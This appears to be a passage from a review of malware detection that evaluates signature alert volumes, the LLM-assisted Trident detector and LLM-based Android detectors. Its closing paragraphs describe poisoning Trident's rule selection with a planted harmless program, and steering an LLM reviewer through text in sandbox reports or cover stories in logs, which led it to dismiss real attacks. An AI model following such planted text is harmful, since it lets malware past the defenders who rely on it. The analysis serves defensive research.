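General signatures quickly overwhelm analysts with false alarms. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's logs and found that 29 general signatures caught 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they caught only 1%. Canale recommends sending rare and severe signals directly to analysts and combining weaker ones before raising an alert. Narrow signatures for confirmed malware fit this approach well.

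### Detectors that may need fewer updates

Waiting would do less harm if detectors went out of date more slowly. *Trident* tries to slow this by looking at what a program does when it runs, because malware authors can change a file's appearance more easily than its behaviour. It uses reports from sandboxes, isolated computers that run a program and record its actions. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the reports on 4,307 malicious programs and wrote 13,998 detection rules. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that passed several checks, one of which was matching none of 7,006 harmless programs.

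Trident then combines three verdicts by majority vote: one from these rules, one from the language model, and one from decision trees that examine the file without running it. The vote matters because the language model alone wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless programs in a test. The researchers set up Trident with the first month of BODMAS files and tested it on the next 12 months:

| Detector | Malware detected | False alarm rate |
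|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, no updates | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, updated monthly with 1% new labels | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident, no updates | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Trident's F1 score started and ended at 0.975, while the score of the decision trees without updates fell from 0.975 to 0.91. On this collection, Trident without updates did slightly better than a conventional classifier with monthly updates.

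The language model may have seen some of this malware during training, since the collection is several years old. To check, the researchers wrote new rules from 2026 malware and tested them on 589 other samples from that year. The rules detected 93.9%, about the same as the 94.2% on the older files. This suggests the result isn't explained by the model remembering the malware. But the training and test files came from the same year, so the test gives little evidence of how well the rules work as they age. Trident also needs a sandbox report for every file, which can take five minutes or more, and the rules often miss malware that detects the sandbox and does nothing.

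Two Android systems that use language models also held up fairly well on apps from 2017 to 2021. *MARD* (2026) kept its F1 score above 0.84. *Moirae* (2026) had an accuracy of about 87–92%, but the share of malware it detected fell to about 77% in 2021. The two papers report different 2021 accuracies for the same older detector, 71.4% and 61.5%, so the size of the new systems' advantage is uncertain.

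Fewer updates give an attacker fewer chances to poison a detector, but Trident's researchers report no test of poisoning. Their rule selection could create a weakness. They kept a rule only if it matched no harmless program, so an attacker who got one harmless program with a certain behaviour into the initial collection could eliminate every rule that detects that behaviour. The program would be correctly labelled and make up about 0.01% of the harmless files. The decision trees and the language model would still vote, so this might not be enough to get malware through.

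An attacker might also try to influence the language model through text in the sandbox report, such as file names. In Canale's simulation, a language model reviewed alerts and wrongly dismissed 31–44% of the attacks among them, and a larger share when attackers had written cover stories into the logs. Trident's other two verdicts should limit the damage, but someone would have to test how well.
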